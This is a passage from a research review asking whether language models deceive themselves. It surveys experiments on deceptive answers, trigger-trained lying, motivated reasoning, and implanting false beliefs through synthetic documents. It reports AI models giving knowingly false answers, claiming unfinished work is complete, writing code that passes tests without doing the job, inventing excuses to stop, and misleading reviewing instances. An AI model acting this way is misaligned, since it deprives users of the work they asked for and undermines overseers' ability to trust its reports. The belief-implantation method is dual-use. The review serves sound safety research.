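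A model that had come to believe its misleading answers should have rated them as likely to be true, so the low ratings suggest lying or indifference. However, the rules for flagging answers made this result likely. GPT-5-Nano was instructed not to flag honest mistakes, so it should have left a false answer unflagged if the model sincerely believed it, since the chain of thought would contain no plan to mislead. The comparison therefore shows that models often doubt an answer when other signs suggest they are deceiving someone, but it provides little evidence about how many of their false answers are sincere. One could estimate that by counting the unflagged MASK answers that contradict the reference but have a high belief rating.

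GPT-5-Nano's flags are also imperfect. Human annotators agreed with 94% of them, and the model flagged 89% of the answers the annotators considered deceptive. Three other models given the same instructions matched its labels on only 70%, 80% and 82% of a sample of 600 answers.

A low belief rating might also reflect the role the model was playing. To test this, Asad and colleagues opened a fresh conversation, showed the same model only the original question and its final answer, and asked again how likely the answer was to be correct. This is close to the private question about the ten files. Qwen's and GLM's average belief in their flagged answers was between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged ones, so the low ratings evidently did not depend on the original instructions. GPT-OSS's belief in its flagged DeceptionBench answers fell from 0.78 to 0.56 in the fresh conversation.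 Its own reasoning may have partly convinced it in the original conversation, but with only 23 answers the drop could easily be chance.

The result is less secure for GLM. Asad and colleagues also asked the model whether each answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False", much as Liang and colleagues measured the shopping assistant's beliefs. On this measure, GLM's flagged DeceptionBench answers scored 0.89 and its unflagged ones 0.93. Asad and colleagues consider this measure unreliable for GLM. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't independently establish which of the two measures is closer to what GLM believes.

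Low belief ratings still help identify deceptive answers. A common score for such a signal is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflagged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Qwen's belief ratings scored 0.88 on DeceptionBench and 0.86 on MASK, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for its commitment ratings. GLM's belief ratings scored 0.72 and 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.65 for its commitment ratings.

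### Making a model sound more certain

Instructions could easily raise commitment. In one comparison, Qwen had to give false answers to ethical dilemmas from the ThoughtCrime test set and make them appear honest. Asad and colleagues then added an instruction to express maximum certainty and report the highest confidence category Qwen could justify. Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its reported belief stayed near the bottom of the scale (0.07 before and 0.05 after). This may partly be because the answer form labeled commitment "Confidence" and belief "Truth Confidence", so Qwen may have taken the instruction to apply only to commitment.

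Another comparison is closer to the human experiments, because the model was free to give true answers. With a prompt to deliver its answer as persuasively as possible, Qwen's average reported belief was about 0.09 higher than with a neutral prompt on both DeceptionBench and MASK. This resembles the shift of about 7 percentage points among debaters who had to argue for a side. But only the persuasive prompt included an instruction to find the answer Qwen believed was factually correct, so Qwen may have chosen answers it had more reason to believe. GLM and GPT-OSS showed smaller changes, most of them indistinguishable from zero. A cleaner test would use the same wording about factual correctness in both prompts.

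### What readers found convincing

Asad and colleagues also asked students to compare two deceptive answers to the same question and choose the one more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. The students, who did not see the models' ratings, chose the answer with the higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons, which Asad and colleagues report as 78%. The 47 exclude 13 comparisons in which both answers had equal commitment and four in which the students found both equally convincing. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 89%.

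One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a version with extra training, described below, so the answers could differ in many ways besides commitment. In a separate test of 231 answers, models' commitment correlated modestly (0.32) with how confident the answers sounded to readers.

If commitment makes an answer persuasive, a model can become more persuasive without changing what it believes. But the students' choices do not show whether belief would have helped too. Researchers could test that, as the Munich experiment did for people, by comparing answers with equal commitment but different reported belief to see whether readers prefer the ones the model rates as true.

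### Fine-tuning on unethical choices

Asad and colleagues next tested whether training could raise commitment as well. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, with no grader judging what the model itself writes. They trained Qwen on about 22,000 ThoughtCrime scenarios, each paired with the unethical option as the example answer. The examples contained no instruction to deceive and no ratings.

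Under the neutral prompt, the fine-tuned model's average commitment was 0.10 higher on DeceptionBench and 0.11 higher on MASK, although the training had not used either test set. Its average belief hardly changed on either. These averages cover all answers, deceptive or not. On questions where both versions of Qwen gave deceptive answers, the share of answers with commitment in the top two categories rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK.

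There is no sign that belief rose among the deceptive answers, a change that an average over all answers could hide. In the fresh conversation, average belief in the flagged DeceptionBench answers was 0.35 for the fine-tuned model and 0.46 for the original model. The two models did not deceive on exactly the same questions, so this does not establish that belief fell, but it makes it less likely that the training had led Qwen to believe its deceptive answers.

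The fine-tuned model could also still recognise deception. Asad and colleagues showed it its own deceptive answers one at a time, with a definition of deception, and it classified 95% to 99% of them as deceptive, compared with 88% to 95% for the original model judging its own. Yet when the fine-tuned model saw a deceptive and a non-deceptive answer to the same DeceptionBench scenario, it predicted 74% of the time that it would give the deceptive one, up from 31% for the original.

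This recognition test was fairly easy because the deceptive answers came from prompts that told the model to answer falsely, and the model could read the chain of thought behind each one. Recognising deception afterward also doesn't show that the model registered it at the time. In the original Qwen, a probe could detect this recognition while the model was judging answers, but found no clear evidence of it while the model was writing them. The model may therefore have been lying or may have been indifferent to the truth.

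These results count against the self-deception prediction because they show that training can make a model more committed to its deceptive answers without making it believe them more. But they are only weak evidence about approval training. Qwen earned no reward for being convincing, and no grader penalised signs of lying, so nothing in the training favoured sincere belief over knowing deception. The examples also taught it which option to choose in a dilemma, so they gave it no specific false factual claim to come to believe.

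### False answers that models rated as true

Asad and colleagues got a very different result from models that had learned to give false answers to factual questions. The models came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open-weight models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators trained each model to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions about a passage if the prompt began with an irrelevant cue, and correct answers otherwise. The cue could be a certain kind of first name, greeting or time of day.

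Asad and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and cue, using 200 questions with the cue and 200 without it. They kept the six combinations in which the model was accurate without the cue, often wrong with it, and usually gave both ratings. The last column of the table shows how well low belief separated false answers given with the cue from correct answers given without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

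| Model and cue | False answers after the cue, out of 200 | Average belief in them | Separation by belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, first name | 188 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B, first name | 97 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-27B, time of day | 160 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, time of day | 193 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, greeting | 145 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, greeting | 119 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

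After the first-name cue, Qwen2.5-72B rated its belief in its false answers almost as high as its belief in its correct ones (0.87 against 0.89). Its commitment ratings and the probabilities of the words it wrote did not distinguish the two either. Gemma also rated its false answers highly after a first name, but it rated its correct answers higher still, so belief identified false answers slightly better than guessing. In the other four combinations, low belief still identified false answers fairly well, even though the models placed 28% to 48% of their false answers in the top two belief categories.

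GPT-5-Nano flagged only 11% to 25% of the false answers in these six combinations, and the models usually treated the false answer as correct in their reasoning. This confirms that false answers can go unflagged when the model giving them shows no sign of knowing they are false, as expected from GPT-5-Nano's instructions.

Asad and colleagues say the models with high ratings behave as though they believe the false answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) suggest in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say false things may instead have learned a "conditioned reflex", in which it gives the false answer with no internal sense that it is false. It might then rate the answer highly just because it usually rates its answers highly. A self-reported rating cannot distinguish this from belief.

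Showing the model its false answer in a fresh conversation without the cue would help test whether it believes the answer outside the original prompt. The ratings in the table come from the same response as the answer, with the cue still in the prompt. Without the cue, Qwen2.5-72B answers 97% of such questions correctly, so it would probably rate its own false answers as false. Any belief in them would then be limited to prompts with the cue, and the model would not also treat the false claim as true in private. Cooney and colleagues note that some earlier researchers counted a model as lying if it held the true belief in any context. They require the model to know that its statement is false in the context where it makes the statement, which better suits a model whose answers depend so heavily on the prompt.

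Even if the models believe their false answers, this is not self-deception in Trivers's sense, because they learned the answers from examples and gained nothing by being convincing. But the experiment supports the idea that training can change what a model reports believing as well as what it claims, which is one condition for self-deception. Approval training resembles this experiment more than it resembles the fine-tuning on unethical choices, because it also reinforces false statements of fact when graders accept them. But the shopping assistant's training reinforced false statements too, and the assistant often reported low belief in them.

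With so few models and cues, it is hard to tell what causes the difference. The model and the kind of question cannot fully explain it, because Qwen2.5-72B rated its false answers at 0.87 after one cue and 0.45 after another.

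## Models persuaded by their own reasoning and reports

A model can act on a false belief that training never stored in its weights. The weights stay fixed while the model works, but what it writes next also depends on its context, the text it is currently processing, which includes its own earlier reasoning and reports. If a model converts seven of ten files but writes that it converted all ten, it may treat that claim as fact when it plans the next step, even though it could still count the files correctly if it checked.

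Developers often split long jobs between several instances, which are separate runs of the same model that may share files but not memory. An instance that takes over a job learns what has happened largely from earlier instances' notes. A false report could therefore persuade the instance that wrote it, or a later one that reads it.

### An essay that changes its author's answers

Soldà and colleagues found that people who wrote essays about how well they had done on a quiz became more confident of their scores. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) describes a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After the model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, its stated attitude to him changed substantially. The change was larger when GPT-4o had freely chosen which essay to write, even though those essays were no better argued. Psychologists see the same effect of choice in people and often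 attribute it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own views.

Writing an essay does not change the weights, so GPT-4o presumably still knew the opposing arguments. But its new answers may not reflect a new belief. A model trained to predict text will predict that an author who has just praised a politician will go on praising him. It will also predict more sincere praise from an author who chose to write it than from one who had to, which could explain the effect of choice. If so, the original attitude should return in a new conversation without the essay. An opinion of a politician is also harder to call false than a count of files.

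### Reasoning towards a trained choice

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to favour one kind of choice and then told it to follow the opposite principle. They studied how this conflict between training and instructions affected the model's chain of thought.

In one task, Howe and Carroll had the model recommend either an immediate payment or a larger one later. For each question, the model wrote 16 replies, each with a chain of thought and an answer. An automated rule gave 1 point for recommending the immediate payment and 0 for anything else, with a small penalty for bad formatting. They then trained the model towards the highest-scoring reply and away from the lowest-scoring one, for ten rounds on roughly 240 questions.

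They tested the model on about 60 new questions, with a prompt that now listed principles favouring long-term benefit. As training went on, the model followed these principles less often. It increasingly argued that its choice was compatible with them, and rarely just ignored them. In one reply, it misread a principle about being helpful and played down another about creating value, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year".

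To measure this, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each chain of thought from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated reasoning). The average rating rose steadily over the ten rounds. It rose in the same way in their other four set-ups, where the model had learned to prefer later payments, safe options, risky options or compliance with harmful requests. Models trained in opposite directions each found reasons for what they had learned to choose, so the training evidently determined which side they argued for.

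One of the researchers also rated 50 replies from the eighth round of the payment task. The two ratings were identical in 27 cases, within one point in 46, and at opposite ends of the scale in one. When Howe and Carroll grouped the ratings into low (1 and 2) and high (3 to 5), agreement was 0.80 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. This is good agreement, but the human rater was not independent and checked only one round of one task.

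The rise in the ratings is harder to interpret, because replies that break a principle probably look more motivated than replies that follow it, and the share of fully genuine reasoning fell about as fast as obedience did. Comparing ratings only among replies that broke the principle could separate motivated reasoning from disobedience. A model that wrote "I am choosing the immediate payment despite the instructions" would be disobedient, but its reasoning would not be motivated in this sense.

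The prompt may also have encouraged rationalisation, because it asked the model which answer it thought correct before having it work through the principles. The model obeyed the principles more often when the prompt told it to follow them directly. In most set-ups, obedience still declined over training and motivated reasoning still increased, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

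They also found that motivated reasoning can mislead a weaker model that reviews the answer.

### Why motivated reasoning does not establish belief

A biased argument in the chain of thought could persuade the model that writes it, or it could have no effect on the model's choice. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from faithfulness, which is whether the chain of thought reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might sincerely follow its own distorted argument, and its chain of thought would then be both motivated and faithful. Or training might already have settled the answer, and the model might add the argument because the prompt required one.

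The second possibility is quite plausible for the payment task. Howe and Carroll think their tasks do not require a chain of thought, so the model could choose the immediate payment without one. One could test whether the argument matters by replacing it partway through with an equally fluent argument for the later payment and letting the model finish. If the model still recommended the immediate payment, its own argument had probably not persuaded it.

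It is also unclear which false belief the model would hold. Training may have given it a preference for early payment, but a preference is not a belief about facts. The false belief would most likely be that taking the money now satisfies the principles in the prompt. Researchers could test for it by showing the model the principles and the recommendation in a fresh conversation and asking whether they are compatible. Howe and Carroll did not report such a test.

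Even if the model did believe its argument, this would not be self-deception as defined here. The reward depended only on the model's choice, so the reasoning could not earn reward by persuading anyone. The principles that the model later explained away were not in its prompt during training, so training never rewarded it for explaining them away. The rationalising appears to be a by-product, like the biased beliefs in Mercier and Sperber's account. A grader who read the reasoning could reward it directly for being convincing, but this experiment had no such grader.

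### Overselling in long jobs

Motivated reasoning may also occur in ordinary work, where nobody has deliberately made training conflict with instructions. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He mostly gave them large, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check, often in an automated system that launched many instances.

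On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone but claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where failure would not be obvious. Its reports often contained long lists of accomplishments, sometimes with check marks, and either left out the gaps or mentioned them in a way that was easy to miss. Greenblatt found Opus 4.6 better in this respect, mainly because it could handle much more text before the problem appeared, but he saw it cheat more often on very hard tasks.

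In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, the model said it had not.

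The models also invented reasons for stopping. When a reviewing model pointed out missing work, they often replied that it could be left for later, that they had already documented it as a limitation, or that they were short of time when there was no time limit. Telling them to be thorough and not stop early was often not enough. Greenblatt eventually required Opus 4.5 to complete a checklist and write a sentence confirming this before it could stop, but it sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist.

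He describes this as effectively lying, but also writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Both statements can be true if the model wrote the sentence to end the job and was indifferent to whether it was true.

### What an admission shows about belief

Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model usually admitted immediately that it had not. In another case, a script for setting up new computers printed errors, but the model reported only that the job was done. When he asked about it later, the model acknowledged that the script had failed. These admissions fit lying or indifference better than a sincere belief that the work was done.

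Greenblatt takes the admissions as a sign that the model might have known "at some level" that its work was unfinished. He is unsure whether the model could readily access this knowledge when it wrote the report, or whether the knowledge was available to the assistant character as opposed to the network that produces that character.

Asking a model about its work can also give it an accurate belief that it seems to have held already. The question leads the model to compare its instructions with its work, perhaps for the first time. One conversation studied in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. A user reported that a program could not find its database tables. The model added code to create the tables and assured the user that they would now exist in time. The model re-examined its code only after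 the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then discovered that the code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

That model may have believed its first report, since it had to investigate before correcting it. In Greenblatt's example of the failed script, the model had already received output containing the errors. To test whether a model needs to investigate further, an investigator could ask it whether the job is complete and allow only a yes or no, with no further reasoning and no access to the files. An accurate answer would suggest that the information was available to the model when it wrote its report, but not that the model had used it.

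Leading questions are another problem. Greenblatt noticed that when asked to look for issues, a model sometimes assumed there was one, and once it kept asking him where the issue was when there was none. A formal test of direct questioning would therefore need to include finished jobs, to check that the model still says they are finished.

The excuses are harder to assess than the reports. A record of the work shows whether a file is missing, but it may not show why the model stopped. Greenblatt writes that it is hard to tell whether the model believes its excuses. When he questioned Opus 4.5 about one, it answered that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives this answer little weight, because the model probably has too little insight into its own processing to do much better than another model reading the same transcript. A model trained on approval might also agree with a user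 who seems to be accusing it.

One of his observations counts somewhat against the idea that the models believed their own excuses. They mostly made excuses to reviewing models, and were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something was missing. A model that believed it had run out of time should give the same explanation to both. However, it may have taken the user's hint as permission to spend longer.

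### Reports that mislead later instances

Some of the clearest candidates for sincere false belief are model instances that read a report on work they did not do. Greenblatt found that models' reports sometimes convinced reviewing instances that the models had achieved something they had not. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Models also got key facts wrong in their own work, apparently because another instance's output had misled them.

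Some instances failed to report cheating even though they had not been misled about it. Greenblatt once asked a model to merge several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. One approach got its excellent results by blatant cheating, but the model did not clearly point this out, and he wasted time developing the result. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it. He suspects later instances fail to report cheating partly because they share the earlier instance's tendencies and partly because its write-up has convinced them.

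A language model running as separate instances has something like the divided mind that von Hippel and Trivers described. Suppose one instance converts seven of ten files and writes "conversion complete" in a progress file. A second instance reads this, believes it and tells the user that all ten are done. The accurate information is still in the first instance's transcript and in the files, but the second instance sees only the false summary. The system as a whole comes close to meeting Pinker's stricter conditions for self-deception, even if neither instance does.

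Such a system could also gain the advantage that Trivers attributed to self-deceivers. If the first instance's chain of thought mentioned three missing files, a grader could find evidence of the deception there. But the second instance never learned about the files, so a grader who read only its work would see no sign of deception and would approve the false report. Training that rewarded the final report could then make the model more likely to write flattering notes and to trust them. Greenblatt's observations do not show that training has done this.

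False notes do get into records that later instances may use. In another of the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, a model added four items to a list of six and reported that there were now fourteen. The wrong total was also in a file that tracked the project's state. The user noticed and asked about it, and the model recounted and corrected the file. If the user hadn't asked, the next instance could easily have started from fourteen.

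In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked six Claude and GPT models to review collections of files. They either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are instances that the main model launches to do part of a job. Requiring subagents made the model and its subagents more likely to open every file between them. But it also made the Claude models' incomplete reviews more likely to mislead the user about what they had covered. Nearly all of the GPT models' incomplete reviews were misleading in both conditions.

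The main instance may have believed subagents that overstated how much they had done. Smyth and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, among other models, and note that Anthropic acknowledges it can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. But the incomplete reviews may also have been closer to complete when subagents were used, which would have given the main instance better reason to think that nothing was missing. Comparing what each subagent reported with what the main instance then told the user would help separate these explanations.

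Giving reviewers the original records helps. Greenblatt got reasonable assessments of fairly simple work when he told a reviewer not to trust existing write-ups. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of checking reports, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with access to the record of the work in both cases. The model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when it was simply asked whether it could find any. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when it followed a procedure for comparing each claim with the evidence and looking for known types of error.

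Greenblatt noticed that reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project when an AI system had already used periodic reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects the work had partly adapted to passing review. If he is right, pressure to pass a check can distort results within a single project, without further training.

### Learned habits or limited ability

Greenblatt thinks these models try to appear successful, but he doubts that they have a coherent plan to deceive. He tentatively suggests that training produced a collection of habits that earned reward, and that these now operate together with motivated reasoning and confabulation (inventing false explanations without meaning to deceive). He expects the main cause to be poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. In training, a model that skipped a difficult part without mentioning it may have scored better than one that tried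 and visibly failed.

This explanation mostly describes indifference to truth, though it allows for some sincere belief in the excuses, and it doesn't require Trivers's mechanism. Greenblatt is less confident about another observation, which is closer to self-deception. The models seemed to avoid testing whether a whole program worked, and instead ran narrow tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that they had learned to associate failing tests with low reward. This resembles the earlier example of a model that learns to skip its final tests.

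OpenAI's experience with an earlier model, o3, supports the idea that grading is to blame. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

Many of the same failures could instead come from limited ability. A model may lose track of what it has done after processing a lot of text, misunderstand a loose specification, or be bad at designing tests. The problems Greenblatt saw were worst on difficult tasks and tended to appear late in a job, as one would expect if the models were reaching their limits. He accepts that he often could not tell an alignment problem from a capability problem.

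Limited ability does not easily explain why the errors favour the model. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a bad job, and when a model did admit failure, it tended to blame something outside its control. The quick admissions also suggest that the models could often have recognised the gap when they wrote their reports.

Task difficulty fits both explanations. Smyth and colleagues point out that as a task gets harder, completing it takes more effort, while claiming to have completed it stays easy. They cite a finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that cheating is concentrated on its hardest tasks. It seems likely that limited ability produces the gaps, and that habits learned in training determine how the model reports them.

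### Forecasts and later measurements

Greenblatt's account is one expert's experience, plus what other users told him. He gives few figures, and he says his way of using the models probably makes the problems more common and more visible. Some people told him that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year these problems would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where even experts often disagree.

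More ordinary use also produces many false reports. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of 339 such claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. This second collection included only conversations in which the model admitted its error after a user challenged it, so it cannot show how often models admit errors when challenged.

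Smyth and colleagues set out to measure the overselling that Greenblatt had described. They gave twelve models five kinds of review task, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and ran each task 20 times per model. All the files fitted within each model's context. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model or a subagent. Another model judged whether the final report claimed a complete review, disclosed that some files had not been read, or left this unmentioned.

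| Model | Reviews | Incomplete | Claimed to be complete | Gap left unmentioned | Gap disclosed | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
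| All twelve models | 1,140 | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Reviews falsely reported as complete missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for reviews in which every file was opened.

The results show that newer models still oversell incomplete work, and that the problem is not limited to Anthropic's models or one user's methods. They don't show whether it has become more or less common, because Smyth and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Their rates also come from tasks they made demanding on purpose, after simpler collections of files failed to produce the behaviour reliably. They deliberately judged only whether the claims matched the record, so a model that had lost track of unread files would count the same as one that had kept track of them.

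Developers' own tests suggest much more progress. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. In this kind of test, the model reads a transcript of a coding job with failures a user might miss, then summarises the work.

Fable 5 nevertheless misled users in three-quarters of its incomplete file reviews. The results may differ partly because the summary test shows the model its failures, while an unread file produces no error message, so the model has to notice the omission itself. A model could be honest about failures it has seen and still give false reports about work it never did. Greenblatt also warned that companies may improve scores on existing measures more than they improve performance on harder work.

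Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on its automated audit of behaviour. This is consistent with the file reviews, where Opus 5 disclosed its gaps more often than the other models in the table. But Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that another model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew was false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. In both findings the models claimed more than they believed, whereas self-deception would have brought their beliefs into line with their claims.

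## Models trained to hold false beliefs

Approval training can produce self-deception only if training can make a model sincerely believe something false. The trigger-trained models rated their own false answers as true, which suggests that it can, but a model could give that rating out of habit without believing the answer. Researchers have obtained better evidence by implanting false beliefs in models and then testing how far the models relied on them.

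Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught Llama-3.3-70B 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
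- Contradictions of basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

### How documents implant a claim

Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, has four steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For a claim that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers, this included invented brain scans and an invented analysis of 14 million trades.
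2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks. It then thinks of specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the target model to predict all this text, much as its developers did in its original training.

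Each synthetic document starts with a tag that the model is not trained to predict. The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The model usually adopted the claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of the original description were enough to make the model repeat the claim when asked directly, but a wide range of documents made it much more likely to use the claim in other reasoning. Citing credible people and institutions in the documents made little difference.

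### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two other methods. One was a persuasive system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation. They used the best of 20 candidate prompts. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to a fact.

To test whether the model used a claim in related reasoning, they gave it tasks that involved the claim only indirectly. If the claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), they might ask the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the claim survived challenge, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that made the claim, and debate the claim for four turns with a second model that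 argued against it.

Finally, they used two kinds of probe. They trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and checked whether it classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. With a second, stricter probe, they looked for any sign that the model still distinguished the implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, trained this probe on all topics but one, and tested it on the remaining topic.

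| Test | Persuasive prompt | Direct edit of weights | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related reasoning | Usually, but less for absurd claims | Rarely | Usually, but less for absurd claims |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often abandons it | Rarely | Usually, except for some absurd claims |
| Ordinary probe reads it as true | Usually, except for the most absurd claims | Rarely | Usually, except for the most absurd claims |
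| Stricter probe fails to detect that it is false | Rarely | Rarely | Only for recent events: all those after the training data ends and three of five before |

Training can therefore give a model false beliefs that affect its work and survive argument. Slocum and colleagues also implanted claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and found that up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning hardly weakened its belief in them. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

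The models were inconsistent about the least plausible beliefs. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That inconsistency falls short of a sincere false belief. The stricter probe's results are harder to interpret, because it may have detected something other than disbelief, such as traces of the unusually many words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

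The results for prompts show that relying on one test is risky. A good prompt changed the model's reasoning and produced a false reading on the ordinary probe, but the model often dropped the claim under pressure.

### What this implies for approval training

Slocum and colleagues found that training implanted a false claim more successfully when the original model gave the claim a higher probability. That probability explained around 60% of the variation on most of their tests. Inflated claims about a model's own work should therefore be relatively easy to implant. "The conversion is complete" contradicts nothing the model learned in its original training, and models often do finish such jobs. If the claim is false, the evidence is in the files, which the model may not have checked.

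Another result suggests that approval training would implant beliefs less easily than training on documents does. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on invented conversations, it absorbed the claims less well if it learned only from the assistant's replies than if it also learned from the user's messages. Approval training likewise reinforces only what the model itself writes.

Labelling every document as false barely weakened the more plausible beliefs. In a second result, the researchers trained the model on conversations whose instructions told it to pretend that the claim was true, and it did not believe the claim once they removed the instructions. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful character. Approval training might similarly teach a model to talk like an enthusiastic salesperson without changing what it believes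 about the product.

### Playing a part or believing it

A model that is pretending to believe a claim can be hard to distinguish from one that does believe it. In a small replication posted on a forum for alignment researchers, a model instructed to pretend that a false claim about honey was true got perfect scores on four basic tests of belief. It scored almost as well when further instructions invited it to doubt the claim.

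Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this problem with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Both sets are false today, so a model that had only become worse at recognising falsehoods should treat both alike. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the statements he would have believed should move further towards "true" than those he would have rejected.

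They used several methods to get models to adopt the characters. The least intensive were a prompt describing the character and a series of biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned models on 300 answers written in character. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit the description over its own out-of-character replies, then trains it on self-descriptions written as the character.

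The comparison included models with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice. These models were tested on other statements, including denials of historical atrocities.

The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. On the probe scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. To test whether the model would defend a claim, the researchers presented the claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

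| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuning on a character's answers produced convincing role-play but little sign of belief. These models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time, yet gave up most of the character's false beliefs after one mild challenge. When challenged on true statements that the character would also have believed, they defended them 64.9% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing with the challenger. They also often retracted the false claim while still speaking as the character.

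Prompts and biographical examples also left the model's representation of truth almost unchanged. This seems to conflict with the finding that prompts can make an ordinary probe misclassify claims. The results probably differ because Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for one specific claim, whereas these prompts only described a person and left the model to infer what that person believed.

Open Character Training had a larger effect. It also made the larger model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. Of these methods, it is the closest to approval training, because part of it rewards preferred replies over others. However, no grader judged whether the replies were convincing, and the results do not separate the effect of the preference training from that of the self-descriptions.

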